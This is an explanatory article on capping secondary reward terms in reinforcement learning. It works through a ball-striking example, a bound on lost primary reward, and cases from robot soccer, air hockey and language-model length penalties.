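# Capping Secondary Reward Terms in Reinforcement Learning

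## Rewards made of several terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems, and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. A designer writes the formula for the reward, and most such formulas have several terms. The primary reward scores success at the task itself, such as hitting the target or answering correctly. The other terms are auxiliary, and the designer adds them to guide learning or to express a lesser preference, such as for speed or short answers.

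An auxiliary term that can grow without limit may give the agent more reward for failing the task than for doing it well. For example, a robot with a bonus for swing speed may learn to swing hard and miss the ball. A common remedy is a cap, which limits a reward term's value from above, below or both. Whether a cap works depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how training turns rewards into behaviour.

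### From rewards to behaviour

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a full game or a robot's attempt that ends when it reaches the goal or falls over. For a language model, an episode is usually one answer, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word).

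Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted. Discounting means that each reward counts for less the later it comes. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with γ = 0.9 and an episode of four steps whose rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The return from the start is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 2 = 2.268. The return from the third step is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. At this discount factor, a reward ten steps away is discounted to about 35% of its value, so a late success adds less to the agent's return than the reward written in the code.

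A return alone is a poor guide to whether an action was good, because some situations are easier than others. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return the agent can expect from each situation. The advantage is the return from an action minus the critic's estimate. Bista illustrates it with a drone that serves as a flying base station for a wireless network. In one situation the critic's estimate is 4.2. Flying to a cluster of high-priority users yields 6.8, staying put 4.0, and heading for the charging station 2.7. All three returns are positive, but the advantages are +2.6, −0.2 and −1.5, so only the first action did better than estimated.

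Training then improves the policy in small steps. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one, making larger changes when the advantage is larger in either direction. Errors in the critic's estimates can make these changes wrong. Bista points out that if the critic underestimates the value of congested situations, many actions taken in them will look artificially good. Some methods for training language models don't use a critic and instead compare several attempts at the same problem.

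The critic learns to predict the total reward, and the advantage measures how far the actual total is above or below that prediction. An action that spoils the task but earns an unexpectedly large bonus has a positive advantage, so training will make it more likely.

### The weighted sum

The usual way of combining terms is to add them, with a weight on the auxiliary one:

r = primary + w × auxiliary

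Each auxiliary term adds another weight. Linear sums of this kind are the most common form for practical reasons. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) cite an older argument that linearity keeps the computation feasible and is generally sufficient, since a designer can put any curve or threshold inside a term and still add up the terms. A capped term, for example, is nonlinear, but the reward is still a linear sum of its terms.

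Shi and Knox also note that only the direction of the weight vector matters, because multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking of behaviours. With one primary reward and one auxiliary term, the designer therefore has only one number to choose, the ratio between their weights. People mostly choose it by trial and error, which Shi and Knox say commonly leads to reward hacking (a high score for behaviour that nobody wanted) and redundant terms.

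Published formulas differ in how they write the ratio, which can mislead a reader who compares weights. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, use (1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary, so that the overall size of the reward stays stable as w changes. Dividing by 1 − w turns this into the form above with a weight of w/(1 − w). Their w of 0.25 is therefore a weight of one third, 0.5 is a weight of 1, and 0.75 is a weight of 3. (Their base reward is also wider than a primary reward, since it includes terms that merely help the agent to learn the task.)

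In tests on simulated robot arms, with auxiliary terms for smooth and economical movement, a weight w of 0.25 was enough to lower the success of two standard algorithms substantially. Training on the base reward first and adding the auxiliary terms later raised the success rate at that weight from 62.1% to 97.6%. At 0.75, the success rate was near zero with either method.

The gain from changing only the order suggests that a large auxiliary term can do harm in two ways. It can shift the best possible behaviour away from the task. It can also leave the best behaviour unchanged but make it hard to find, because a penalty on every movement discourages the agent from trying the movements that would teach it the task. Caps address the first problem directly but help only indirectly with the second.

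### Why designers add terms

The oldest reason for adding terms to a reward is that success can be rare. If an agent is rewarded only when a whole program passes its tests, it may go a long time without any reward to learn from. A term for partial progress gives it some reward before then. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for training models to write and repair code, finds such signals useful where success is rare but does not treat them as substitutes for correctness.

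In robotics, rewards often include extra terms to protect the hardware, because a policy that completes the task with violent, jerky motions can damage the robot. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) describes a reward with 14 terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. Some terms reward the task itself, which is to follow a commanded velocity without falling. Others smooth the actions and discourage excessive torque, and others penalise stomping, slipping feet and tilted bodies so that the gait looks natural.

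When the task is to get somewhere, the reward often includes a term for speed. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, gives a formula with two terms. The first is a coefficient times the car's speed, rescaled to run from 0 at minimum speed to 1 at maximum. The second subtracts another coefficient for a collision. The speed term has a ceiling at every step because the car has a top speed.

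For language models, secondary reward terms usually concern form and length. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek combined a reward for correct answers with an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Its researchers later added a term for keeping to one language, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. They found that this term slightly reduced performance, but kept it because readers preferred the result. It is properly a secondary preference because the designers knew the loss was small when they accepted it. Brevity terms address a different complaint, that models reason at great length about easy questions.

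Another reason to add terms is to encourage exploration. Many algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly so that it does not settle on one behavior too early. The evidence that this helps is mixed. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) cites one group that reported better exploration and another that found no benefit in continuous control, where actions such as a robot's joint movements can take any value within a range.

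### Lower weights, capped terms and clipped sums

A designer who worries that an auxiliary term is too strong can lower its weight, cap it, or clip the whole reward. Clipping imposes a cap by replacing every value beyond the limit with the limit. People confuse these operations because all three make numbers smaller, but they affect the ranking of outcomes differently.

At the end of an episode, a hypothetical robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, plus a speed bonus with no upper limit.

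| Episode | Plain sum | Weight on bonus cut to 0.1 | Bonus capped at 3 | Whole sum clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered, bonus 2 | 12 | 10.2 | 12 | 1 |
| Parcel dropped, bonus 20 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Parcel dropped, bonus 200 | 200 | 20 | 3 | 1 |

With the plain sum, dropping the parcel earns more reward than delivering it. The lower weight corrects this for a bonus of 20 but not for a bonus of 200, because it only raises the bonus size at which failure earns more. An even lower weight would raise that threshold further, but ordinary differences in speed would then barely affect the reward. The cap prevents the problem for a bonus of any size. Clipping the whole sum gives all three episodes the same reward, so the agent has no reason to deliver anything.

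Lowering a term's weight does limit its contribution if the raw quantity has a maximum, as a proportion or a speed with an upper limit does. Even then, a term with a small weight may still do harm. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that a length penalty on wrong answers led to a collapse in both reasoning length and accuracy, even though its weight was one-thirtieth that of the brevity bonus on right answers.

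Researchers have long clipped the whole reward, but for reasons other than keeping its terms in order. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that learned seven video games whose scores differed greatly in scale. Its designers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. They warned that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of rewards of 1 and 1000, which become indistinguishable after clipping.

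Clipping can have a large effect on behaviour. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent with clipped rewards optimises the frequency of rewards rather than their sum. This suits many Atari games, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that overall results tend to be good, but that games such as Bowling and Skiing become impossible to solve. The danger is clearer when a reward has several terms, because once the auxiliary term alone reaches the limit, success adds nothing to the clipped total.

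Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this clipping as a way to discourage large updates. Most PPO code also clips gradients, which limits the size of each change to the network. Neither operation changes the reward, so neither limits how much an auxiliary term can add to it.

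### The agent maximises the sum

The main worry about auxiliary terms is that the agent maximises the sum of all the terms, regardless of which one the designer meant to come first. The agent receives only a single number, so 5 points for speed count as much as 5 points for success, and if the speed points are easier to get, training will favour them. A term stays secondary only if the reward values keep it secondary in every episode the agent can bring about, including those the designer didn't have in mind.

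A brevity term can outweigh the reward for correctness even when its coefficient is small. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard form in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1 minus a small factor times its length in tokens. The factor is small to keep length from dominating the reward. But if it is 0.0001, a right answer of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, less than a wrong answer.

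A bounded term can still be too large. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward then adds or subtracts the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, depending on whether longer or shorter reasoning has worked better on that question. The length term is meant to be secondary, but its range is 1, the same as that of correctness. It cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, but at the extremes it can remove the difference between them. When the formula favours short answers, a right answer of maximum length scores 0, about the same as a very short wrong one. When it favours long answers, a wrong answer of maximum length scores 1, about the same as a very short right one.

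Such ties are hard to spot by eye when a reward has many terms. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics using the sum of three fixed rewards for format and correctness, in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. With these rewards, a wrong answer in perfect format earns 3.5 out of a possible 8. They then had another language model write 50 more terms and tried adding some of them to the sum. The best combination raised the F1 score (a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1) from 0.609 to 0.795, while five terms drawn at random lowered it to 0.047.

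A designer can work through the problem in this order:

1. Work out the auxiliary range, which is the difference between the most and the least that the auxiliary term can add to the return, and compare it with what success adds.
2. If the range is too large, choose a form for the cap and decide where in the formula it belongs.
3. Check any term that pays at every step, since small payments add up over a long episode.
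4. Look for constant amounts in the reward, which can make it pay to prolong an episode or to cut it short.
5. Find out whether the learning algorithm rescales rewards in a way that cancels the cap.
6. Where a cap is not enough, make the auxiliary term depend on success, or rank the goals explicitly.
7. Test the reward on invented episodes before training, and log each term separately during it.

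## Working out what the auxiliary term can buy

The first check is how much primary reward the agent would give up to increase the auxiliary term. In a simple task, the designer can calculate this with a few lines of algebra. In most real tasks, the designer has to settle for an upper limit on this amount, which requires much less information.

### A shot at a target

Suppose a robot strikes a ball at a target and chooses only the speed of the shot, v, from 0 to 20 m/s. Faster shots miss more often, and the chance of a hit is

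p(v) = 1 − v²/400

A shot at 10 m/s hits 75% of the time, and a shot at 20 m/s never hits. The primary reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so its expected value is p(v), the probability of a hit at speed v. Without another reward term, the agent does best by shooting as slowly as possible. A real ball at 0 m/s would never arrive, but this formula keeps the arithmetic simple.

The designer wants firmer shots and adds a speed bonus of 0.1v, which the robot collects whether or not it hits. The expected return and its derivative are now

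J(v) = 1 − v²/400 + 0.1v

J′(v) = 0.1 − v/200

In the derivative, 0.1 is the bonus gained from one more metre per second, and v/200 is the hit reward lost. The gain exceeds the loss at every speed below 20 m/s and equals it at 20 m/s, so the fastest shot gets the highest reward. That shot never hits, but its total reward is 0 + 2 = 2, twice that of a slow shot that always hits.

If we cap the bonus at 0.6, its value for a shot at 6 m/s, nothing changes below 6 m/s, where the derivative is still positive (0.07 as the speed reaches 6 m/s). Above 6 m/s the bonus stops growing, so the derivative is −v/200 and more speed only lowers the hit rate. The best speed is therefore 6 m/s. A shot at that speed hits 1 − 36/400 = 91% of the time and earns 0.91 + 0.6 = 1.51. A shot at 20 m/s now earns only 0.6.

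Halving the weight instead gives J′(v) = 0.05 − v/200, which is zero at 10 m/s. The agent then hits 75% of the time and earns 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

| Speed bonus | Best speed | Hits | Return | Auxiliary range (B) | Primary reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1v | 20 m/s | 0% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1v, capped at 0.6 | 6 m/s | 91% | 1.51 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.05v | 10 m/s | 75% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
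| 0.05v, capped at 0.3 | 6 m/s | 91% | 1.21 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The last row combines the two remedies and ends at the same speed as the third row. With the cap at 6 m/s, any weight above 0.03 leads to a 6 m/s shot, so the designer can choose the speed directly without setting the weight precisely. Without a cap, the best speed is 200 times the weight, up to the limit of 20 m/s, so any error in the weight below that limit changes the speed.

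### The loss is at most B

This calculation needs the curve p(v), and designers seldom know it before training. A cruder result needs only the auxiliary range, B.

Write P(π) for the expected primary return of a policy π, and A(π) for its expected auxiliary return. Let π* be the policy that maximises P alone, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises the sum. Then:

1. P(π̂) + A(π̂) ≥ P(π*) + A(π*), because π̂ maximises the sum.
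2. P(π*) − P(π̂) ≤ A(π̂) − A(π*), by moving terms across.
3. P(π*) − P(π̂) ≤ B, because two values of A cannot differ by more than B.

The left side of the last line is the primary return the agent gives up. The proof requires no assumption about the task or the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

For the bonus capped at 0.6, B is 0.6, so the agent must still hit at least 40% of the time. It hits 91% of the time, a loss of 0.09. The guarantee is much looser because it has to cover the worst possible trade-off, which a designer who knows only B can't rule out. Suppose the chance of a hit fell to 40% at any speed above zero. A shot at 6 m/s would then earn 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, exactly as much as the slow shot that always hits, and the agent could lose the full 0.6 without lowering its return.

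Since B is a difference, a penalty ranging from −0.6 to 0 has the same B as a bonus ranging from 0 to 0.6. The combined B of several auxiliary terms is at most the sum of their ranges, which can be large even if each term looks harmless alone.

A designer who has already trained an agent on the primary reward alone can get a tighter limit from the second line of the proof. If that agent shoots at 4 m/s, it would already earn a bonus of 0.4. Adding the capped bonus to its training can raise that by at most 0.2, so the agent will give up at most 0.2 in hits.

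Two bonuses with the same B can still produce quite different behaviour. A bonus of 0.03v without a cap has a range of 0.6 over the 20 m/s, the same as 0.1v with a cap at 0.6. On the original shot both lead to 6 m/s. On harder or easier shots they part ways:

| Chance of a hit | 0.03v, no cap | 0.1v, capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder: 1 − v²/100, and 0 from 10 m/s | 1.5 m/s, 98% hits | 5 m/s, 75% hits |
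| Original: 1 − v²/400 | 6 m/s, 91% hits | 6 m/s, 91% hits |
| Easier: 1 − v²/1600 | 20 m/s, 75% hits | 6 m/s, 98% hits |

The weight sets how many hits the agent will give up for one more metre per second, and the cap sets the speed beyond which it will give up none. On the harder shot the agent stops at 5 m/s, below the cap, so the larger weight causes the loss. On the easier shot extra speed loses few hits, and without a cap the agent keeps accelerating to the limit. All six losses are well within 0.6, but a designer who expects hard shots should choose the weight carefully as well as the cap.

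### When no failure may outscore a success

Many designers want a stronger condition, that no failed episode should ever receive a higher return than a successful one. If the main reward is S for success and 0 for failure, the worst case is a failure with the largest auxiliary return compared with a success with the smallest. The failure always receives the lower return if B is smaller than S.

The bonus capped at 0.6 passes this test because the fastest miss earns 0.6 and the slowest hit earns 1. The uncapped bonus, 0.1v, fails because a miss at 20 m/s earns 2 and a hit at 5 m/s earns 1.5. The bound on the loss still holds for the uncapped bonus, but it is useless because it limits the loss to 2 when the agent can lose at most 1 anyway.

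Passing the test doesn't guarantee a high success rate, though. With a bonus of 0.05v, a miss at 20 m/s earns 1, the same as the slowest hit and less than any other hit, but the best policy still misses a quarter of its shots. The robot chooses a speed before it knows whether the ball will hit, so it compares average rewards, and a larger bonus can make up for a somewhat lower chance of a hit. The stronger condition guarantees only that a policy that always succeeds earns more than one that always fails. A policy that sometimes fails may still earn the most, even when the agent could always succeed. For example, with the bonus capped at 0.6, a shot at 0 m/s always hits and earns 1, while a shot at 6 m/s misses 9% of the time but earns 1.51 on average.

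When success is a matter of chance, it is more useful to divide the bound by S, which shows that the success rate can fall at most B/S below the best attainable rate. The parcel robot from the previous section earns 10 for a delivery and a speed bonus of up to 3, so its success rate can fall by at most 30 percentage points.

A designer can lower this ratio by lowering the cap on the bonus or raising the reward for a hit. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points in the ball-striking example, a bonus of 0.1v would have to be capped at 0.05, its value at 0.5 m/s, which is too slow to be useful. The true curve would allow a cap at about 4.5 m/s for the same loss. Raising the reward for a hit to 10 and leaving the bonus uncapped would guarantee a loss of no more than 20 points, and the actual best speed would be 2 m/s, with 99% hits. The bound is therefore most useful as a quick test for danger.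 If B/S is small, the auxiliary term can do little harm to the best policy, but if it is large, the designer needs to learn more about the trade-off or change the reward.

### What the bound leaves out

B must bound the total auxiliary reward over the whole episode. If the robot earns its speed bonus at every step, a cap of 0.6 per step allows a total of 30 over 50 steps. Discounting also shrinks a late success more than an early bonus, so the designer has to compare B with the discounted value of success.

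The bound also applies to the exact optimum, which training may never reach. If training stops at a policy whose total return is e below the maximum, the same three-line argument bounds the loss only by B + e, and the reward does not limit e.

A simulated air hockey robot shows how large e can be. In *Learning Control for Air Hockey Striking using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taitler and Shimkin (2017) trained it to strike a stationary puck into the opponent's goal, with a small penalty for every step. They first used Double DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the return of each possible action. At two of the three settings tried, the score rose and then fell to −150, the total penalty for an episode that runs to its time limit. The agent was switching between two opposite actions, so it stood still. A modified version of the algorithm, which sometimes showed the agent a crude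 policy of moving towards the puck, reached near-optimal scores under the same reward. The collapse was therefore a failure of learning, and calculating B would not have predicted it.

### Hidden caps in striking rewards

Taitler and Shimkin's reward has much the same structure as the ball-striking example. When the mallet strikes the puck, the agent receives a fixed amount for contact, the square of the puck's speed towards a target point on the goal line, and an accuracy term. The accuracy term equals a constant c if the puck arrives within a window around the target, and decreases the further outside the window it lands. The formula caps the accuracy term at c but sets no limit on the speed term.

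Because the speed is squared, each further increase adds more to the reward than the last. Going from 1 to 2 m/s adds 3, and going from 9 to 10 m/s adds 19. Counting only the speed toward the target penalises bad aim only weakly. A puck that leaves 10 degrees off line still gets 97% of the speed reward it would get if it went straight. Precise aim therefore depends on the accuracy term, and c has to be large enough relative to the square of the puck's maximum speed.

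That speed is finite because the simulated mallet has a maximum speed and a maximum force. Such motor limits act as a hidden cap, and they appear to have mattered here, since the trained agent drove the mallet at full force along one axis. The agent was still aiming, as it also curved round the puck to send it towards the middle of the goal. It is unknown how much the speed term reduced accuracy, because Taitler and Shimkin report total scores without separate figures for puck speed or hits.

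The hidden cap is easier to calculate in a simulated soccer game with wheeled robots. In *Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) add a speed term, 3.92 times the robot's speed at contact, to an aim term, 3 cos θ. The angle θ measures how far off centre the robot meets the ball. The robot can only drive forwards, drive backwards or stop, and its steady speed is 2.55 m/s. The speed term therefore reaches about 10, while the aim term is 3 when the aim is perfect.

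On the arithmetic alone, the agent could score higher by trading away all of its aim for speed. It may not face that trade-off, since a robot that can time a full-speed run well may have both. The best average score in the experiments was 6.8, less than the speed term alone can add for one full-speed contact. We can't tell from the total score whether the robot was missing the ball, hitting it too slowly or hitting it off centre.

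Some designers write the physical limit into the reward formula. RLGym's *training an agent*, a guide for the car-football game Rocket League, divides the ball's speed towards the goal by the game's maximum ball speed and replaces negative values with 0. Each reward therefore lies between 0 and 1, and anyone reading the code can see that range.

A limit that exists only in the hardware or the simulator can change without anyone editing the reward function. If a team fits motors that double the puck's top speed, the range of a linear speed term doubles and the range of a squared one quadruples. The designer should then recalculate B, even though the reward formula is the same.

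An explicit cap can also be too high to have any effect. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) rewards a humanoid robot for the ball's speed towards the goal, capped at 6.0 to stop the agent from exploiting the term with excessive ball speeds. The highest ball speed they report for the trained policy is 4.13 m/s. At those speeds the reward is the same with or without the cap, and the robot's own strength limits how fast the ball goes. The cap would have to be lower than 4.13 to restrain ordinary kicks. It may still help during training, for instance if a simulator fault sends the ball off at an impossible speed.

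### Fast and inaccurate kicks

The clearest documented case of a speed reward producing inaccurate behaviour comes from a simulated humanoid 50 cm tall. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, Spraggett (2023) rewarded the robot with the sum of its speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the goal, with no cap on either. The robot learned to kick without falling, but its progress levelled off and its kicks were inaccurate. Spraggett then continued training with penalties for sending the ball outside a range of directions and limits on how far the robot could move forward after the kick. Accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, while kick speed fell from 1.5 to 1.3 m/s.

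The robot gave up 13% of its speed and gained 70 percentage points of accuracy, but the original reward gave no credit for that gain because it had no term for reaching the target. It encouraged aim only by counting the ball's speed in the direction of the goal. A kick at 1.5 m/s that is less than about 30 degrees off line therefore scores higher than a perfectly aimed kick at 1.3 m/s. The later training allowed the ball an error of 5 degrees. A cap on speed alone would have removed the reason to kick harder than the cap, but small errors of aim would still have barely reduced the reward.

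Some of the new limits were so strict that they weakened the kicks, so Spraggett had to relax them and train again. Developing the kick took 33 experiments. With the final policy, the robot still fell in 20% of attempts. It never fell with its older, hand-designed kick, but that kick reached only 0.3 m/s and 40% accuracy. These percentages come from ten attempts each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The learned skills also failed to transfer from the first simulator to other settings, so the figures may not hold for a physical robot.

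While refining their humanoid, Xu and colleagues found that it was reckless as well as inaccurate. It turned sharply while searching for the ball and kicked too violently, which they considered a risk to safety and stability. They blame the uneven timing of the rewards. The expected reward for ball speed peaks at the moment of the kick, so penalties with a fixed weight are out of proportion there. They switched to a training algorithm that limits the total penalty at each step, and compared it with PPO using two fixed penalty weights.

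| Training method | Goals scored | Peak ball speed | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on penalties | 79.5% | 1.05 m/s | 108.6 J/s |
| PPO, penalty weight 1.0 | 64.8% | 1.41 m/s | 255.8 J/s |
| PPO, penalty weight 1.5 | 43.4% | 1.21 m/s | 185.7 J/s |

The first PPO robot kicked about a third harder than the robot trained with the limit, and scored less often. The heavier penalty slowed the kicks but lowered the success rate further. Slower kicks are therefore not necessarily more accurate, and weakening the speed term may not cure wild behaviour. The speeds in this comparison are much lower than the 4.13 m/s given elsewhere in the same work, so they are only useful for comparing the three methods. All three robots trained with the same cap on ball speed, so the comparison does not show what a tighter cap would have done.

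A reward can also include, from the start, a penalty for movement in the wrong direction. *RobocupGym* (2024), a set of simulated soccer tasks, rewards the ball's forward position and speed a short time after the kick and subtracts a penalty for sideways movement to encourage straight kicks.

In table tennis, too, a speed bonus made a robot's returns faster and less precise, according to *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots* (2020).

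### Paying more for success

An uncapped speed term can be harmless if the success reward is much larger. *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots* (2026) gives an air hockey robot a reward of 20 for driving the puck past a set line at a forward speed of at least 0.1 m/s. The robot also earns 0.2 times the puck's forward speed at each step while the mallet is touching the puck. At 5 m/s that is 1 per step, so the robot would need 20 steps of contact to match the success reward, and a fast puck leaves the mallet long before then. The robot succeeded in 96–98% of attempts. The speed required for success is low, though, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that need both power and precision.

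*Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more careful attempt to size success against the whole episode. Once the puck is in the opponent's half, the agent earns 1.5 times its forward speed at each step, with the speed clipped at 3 m/s. The most it can earn per step is therefore 4.5. The formula multiplies the reward at the end of the episode by

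K = (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and h is the maximum number of steps. K is what a payment of 1 at every step would add up to after discounting. A goal is worth between 1K and 1.5K, depending on how close to the centre the puck enters.

Even so, the formula alone does not keep speed secondary. If the puck could travel at 3 m/s in the opponent's half for the whole episode, the speed term would add up to 4.5K, three times the best goal. In practice, a fast puck soon reaches the far end and the episode ends, so the length of the table keeps the total much lower. B therefore depends on the longest time a puck can keep moving fast on that table. Calculating it from the clip and the step limit would overestimate it, and looking at a single step would underestimate it.

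The end-of-episode rewards need the same check. As printed, the formula gives 2K for a near miss that hits the wall at the opponent's end. This is more than any goal earns, even before the speed term is added, though it may be a misprint. In tests on a real robot, the paper's new training method earned a much higher total reward than an existing one, and its authors attribute the difference mainly to faster hitting. With a reward like this, a higher total is not evidence that the robot scored more goals.

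## Choosing the form and place of the cap

In the ball-striking example, the robot settled at 6 m/s because its bonus stopped growing there. A bonus with the same auxiliary range but a different shape would have made it settle at a different speed. The designer also has to decide whether to cap one term or the whole reward, because the effects are very different.

### Four shapes for one speed bonus

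A hard cap, min(v, v_max), clips the speed term at v_max. A saturating curve, such as tanh or a sigmoid, gradually approaches a ceiling without reaching it. A target-matching reward, exp(−(v − v*)²/σ²), peaks at a chosen speed v* and falls on both sides, more steeply if the width σ is small. A tolerance band gives a fixed reward for any speed between two limits and none outside them.

The table applies each shape to the original shot, which hits with probability 1 − v²/400. All four bonuses have a range of about 0.6. The slope is the extra bonus for one more metre per second.

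| Form | Bonus at speed v | Slope at 1 m/s | Slope at 6 m/s | Slope at 12 m/s | Best speed | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 0.1 × min(v, 6) | 0.1 | 0.1 below, 0 above | 0 | 6 m/s | 91% |
| Saturating curve | 0.6 × tanh(v/6) | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 6.8 m/s | 88% |
| Target matching | 0.6 × exp(−(v − 6)²/9) | 0.041 | 0 | −0.015 | 5.8 m/s | 92% |
| Tolerance band | 0.6 from 1.8 to 9 m/s, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 m/s | 99% |

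Unlike the hard cap, the tanh curve is still rising at 6 m/s. Its slope there is 0.042, while one more metre per second reduces the reward from hits by only 0.03, so the agent goes on to 6.8 m/s. On the harder shot from the previous section, it would stop at 3.6 m/s and hit 87% of the time, while the hard cap led to 5 m/s and a 75% hit rate. The smooth curve gives up fewer hits when extra speed hurts accuracy more, but the designer can't read the final speed off the formula.

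Target matching is the only one of the four that smoothly pushes the agent to slow down when it goes too fast. The agent settles slightly below the target speed because the top of the curve is almost flat, so the last 0.2 m/s would lose more reward through hits than it would add in bonus. With a band, the agent settles at the slowest speed that still earns the bonus. If going faster reduces the other rewards, the lower edge of the band is effectively the target, and the designer should set it accordingly.

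The corner in the hard cap does little harm in reinforcement learning, because standard algorithms such as PPO don't differentiate the reward formula. The slope still matters, because it determines how much the reward differs between two attempts at slightly different speeds, and the advantage depends on that difference.

### A hard cap in a shooting reward

In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *HierKick*, a humanoid robot walks up to a ball, dribbles it and shoots. When the ball is close to both the robot and the goal, the reward is

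direction + μ × min(v_max, α × speed)

The direction term is the cosine of the angle between the robot's movement and the line from the ball to the goal, so it lies between −1 and 1. α scales the robot's speed before the cap applies. The cap therefore takes effect at a speed of v_max/α, and the speed term can add at most μ × v_max at each step. Raising α makes the bonus rise faster and level off at a lower speed, but doesn't change its maximum.

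Separating direction from speed limits how much speed can make up for poor aim. The air hockey reward had no such limit, because the agent earned the squared speed towards the target. With separate terms, the limit is μ × v_max, but even a small value allows a large error in direction because the cosine is nearly flat around zero. If μ × v_max is 0.5, a robot moving at full speed 60 degrees off target earns as much as a very slow robot with perfect aim. If it is 0.1, the same is true at 26 degrees. A designer who wants precision should make the aim term steeper as well as capping the speed term.

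The robot scored in 95.2% of simulated trials and 80% of real ones. These results are weak evidence for the cap because none of the reported comparisons included training without it.

### Rewards for matching a target speed

A hard cap suits a task where any speed above the limit is good enough. For a pass, the ball can also travel too fast, so target matching is a better fit. Kim, Jung and Lee (2025), in *PhysicsFC*, trained a simulated footballer to kick the ball at a velocity chosen by the user, from 5 to 35 m/s. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

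exp(−(‖target velocity − ball velocity‖ / target speed)²)

Velocity includes both direction and speed, so this single error covers both aim and power. A kick at the right speed but 10 degrees off line earns 97% of the maximum, about the same share as in the air hockey formula. Unlike in that formula, kicking harder doesn't recover the lost 3%, because extra speed moves the ball's velocity further from the target.

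Dividing the error by the target speed keeps the exponential reward from being almost flat far from the target. Without the division, if the user asks for 35 m/s and the ball barely moves, the error is about 35, and exp(−35²) is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The reward for a slightly better kick is also zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from. With the division, the reward for a ball that barely moves is about e⁻¹, or 37% of the maximum, for any target speed, and each improvement raises it noticeably. The drawback is that a feeble touch already gets the agent more than a third of the maximum reward. The reward is also 37% of the maximum when the ball goes in the right direction at twice the target speed.

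For dribbling, Kim and colleagues multiplied the squared error by 10, which makes the reward fall much faster as the error grows. They compared training with and without the division, counting an attempt as successful if the ball came within 10% of the target speed before the target changed five seconds later. The footballer met 90.3% of its targets with the division and 71.7% without it.

### Why exponential tracking can make a robot stop

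The flat part of an exponential reward is more dangerous when progress carries a risk. In the ball-striking example, suppose the designer narrows the target-matching bonus from a width of 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s. The best speed is still close to 6 m/s. But if the agent begins with shots slower than about 2.7 m/s, hitting slightly faster loses more reward through missed hits than it gains from the bonus. Training will then push the agent towards 0 m/s unless it tries much faster shots by chance.

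*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in a 90 cm humanoid that follows a commanded walking velocity over obstacles. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With the exponential tracking reward alone, it never crossed. A common remedy is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal, but this robot could not measure its position in the world.

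They instead added a tolerance band, a bonus of 1.5 for every step in which the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The exact tracking term has a weight of 2. If its width is half the commanded speed, for example, a robot standing still earns 2e⁻⁴, or about 0.04, for tracking, and one creeping forward at 30% of the commanded speed earns 0.28. The bonus raises the reward for creeping to 1.78, which makes slow progress well worth attempting.

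The band rewards the robot for moving at roughly the right pace, and the exponential term rewards it for matching the command closely once it can. With the band alone, the robot could keep moving at 30% of the commanded speed indefinitely. The final system crossed simulated stepping stones and beams in 99.9% of trials, but no reported experiment removes only the band, so its contribution to that result is unknown.

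The width σ of an exponential reward is therefore as important as its target. The slope is steepest at about 0.7σ from the target. It falls to about 9% of that maximum at 2σ and to less than a thousandth at 3σ. As a rough rule, σ should be at least half the distance between the target and what the untrained agent does.

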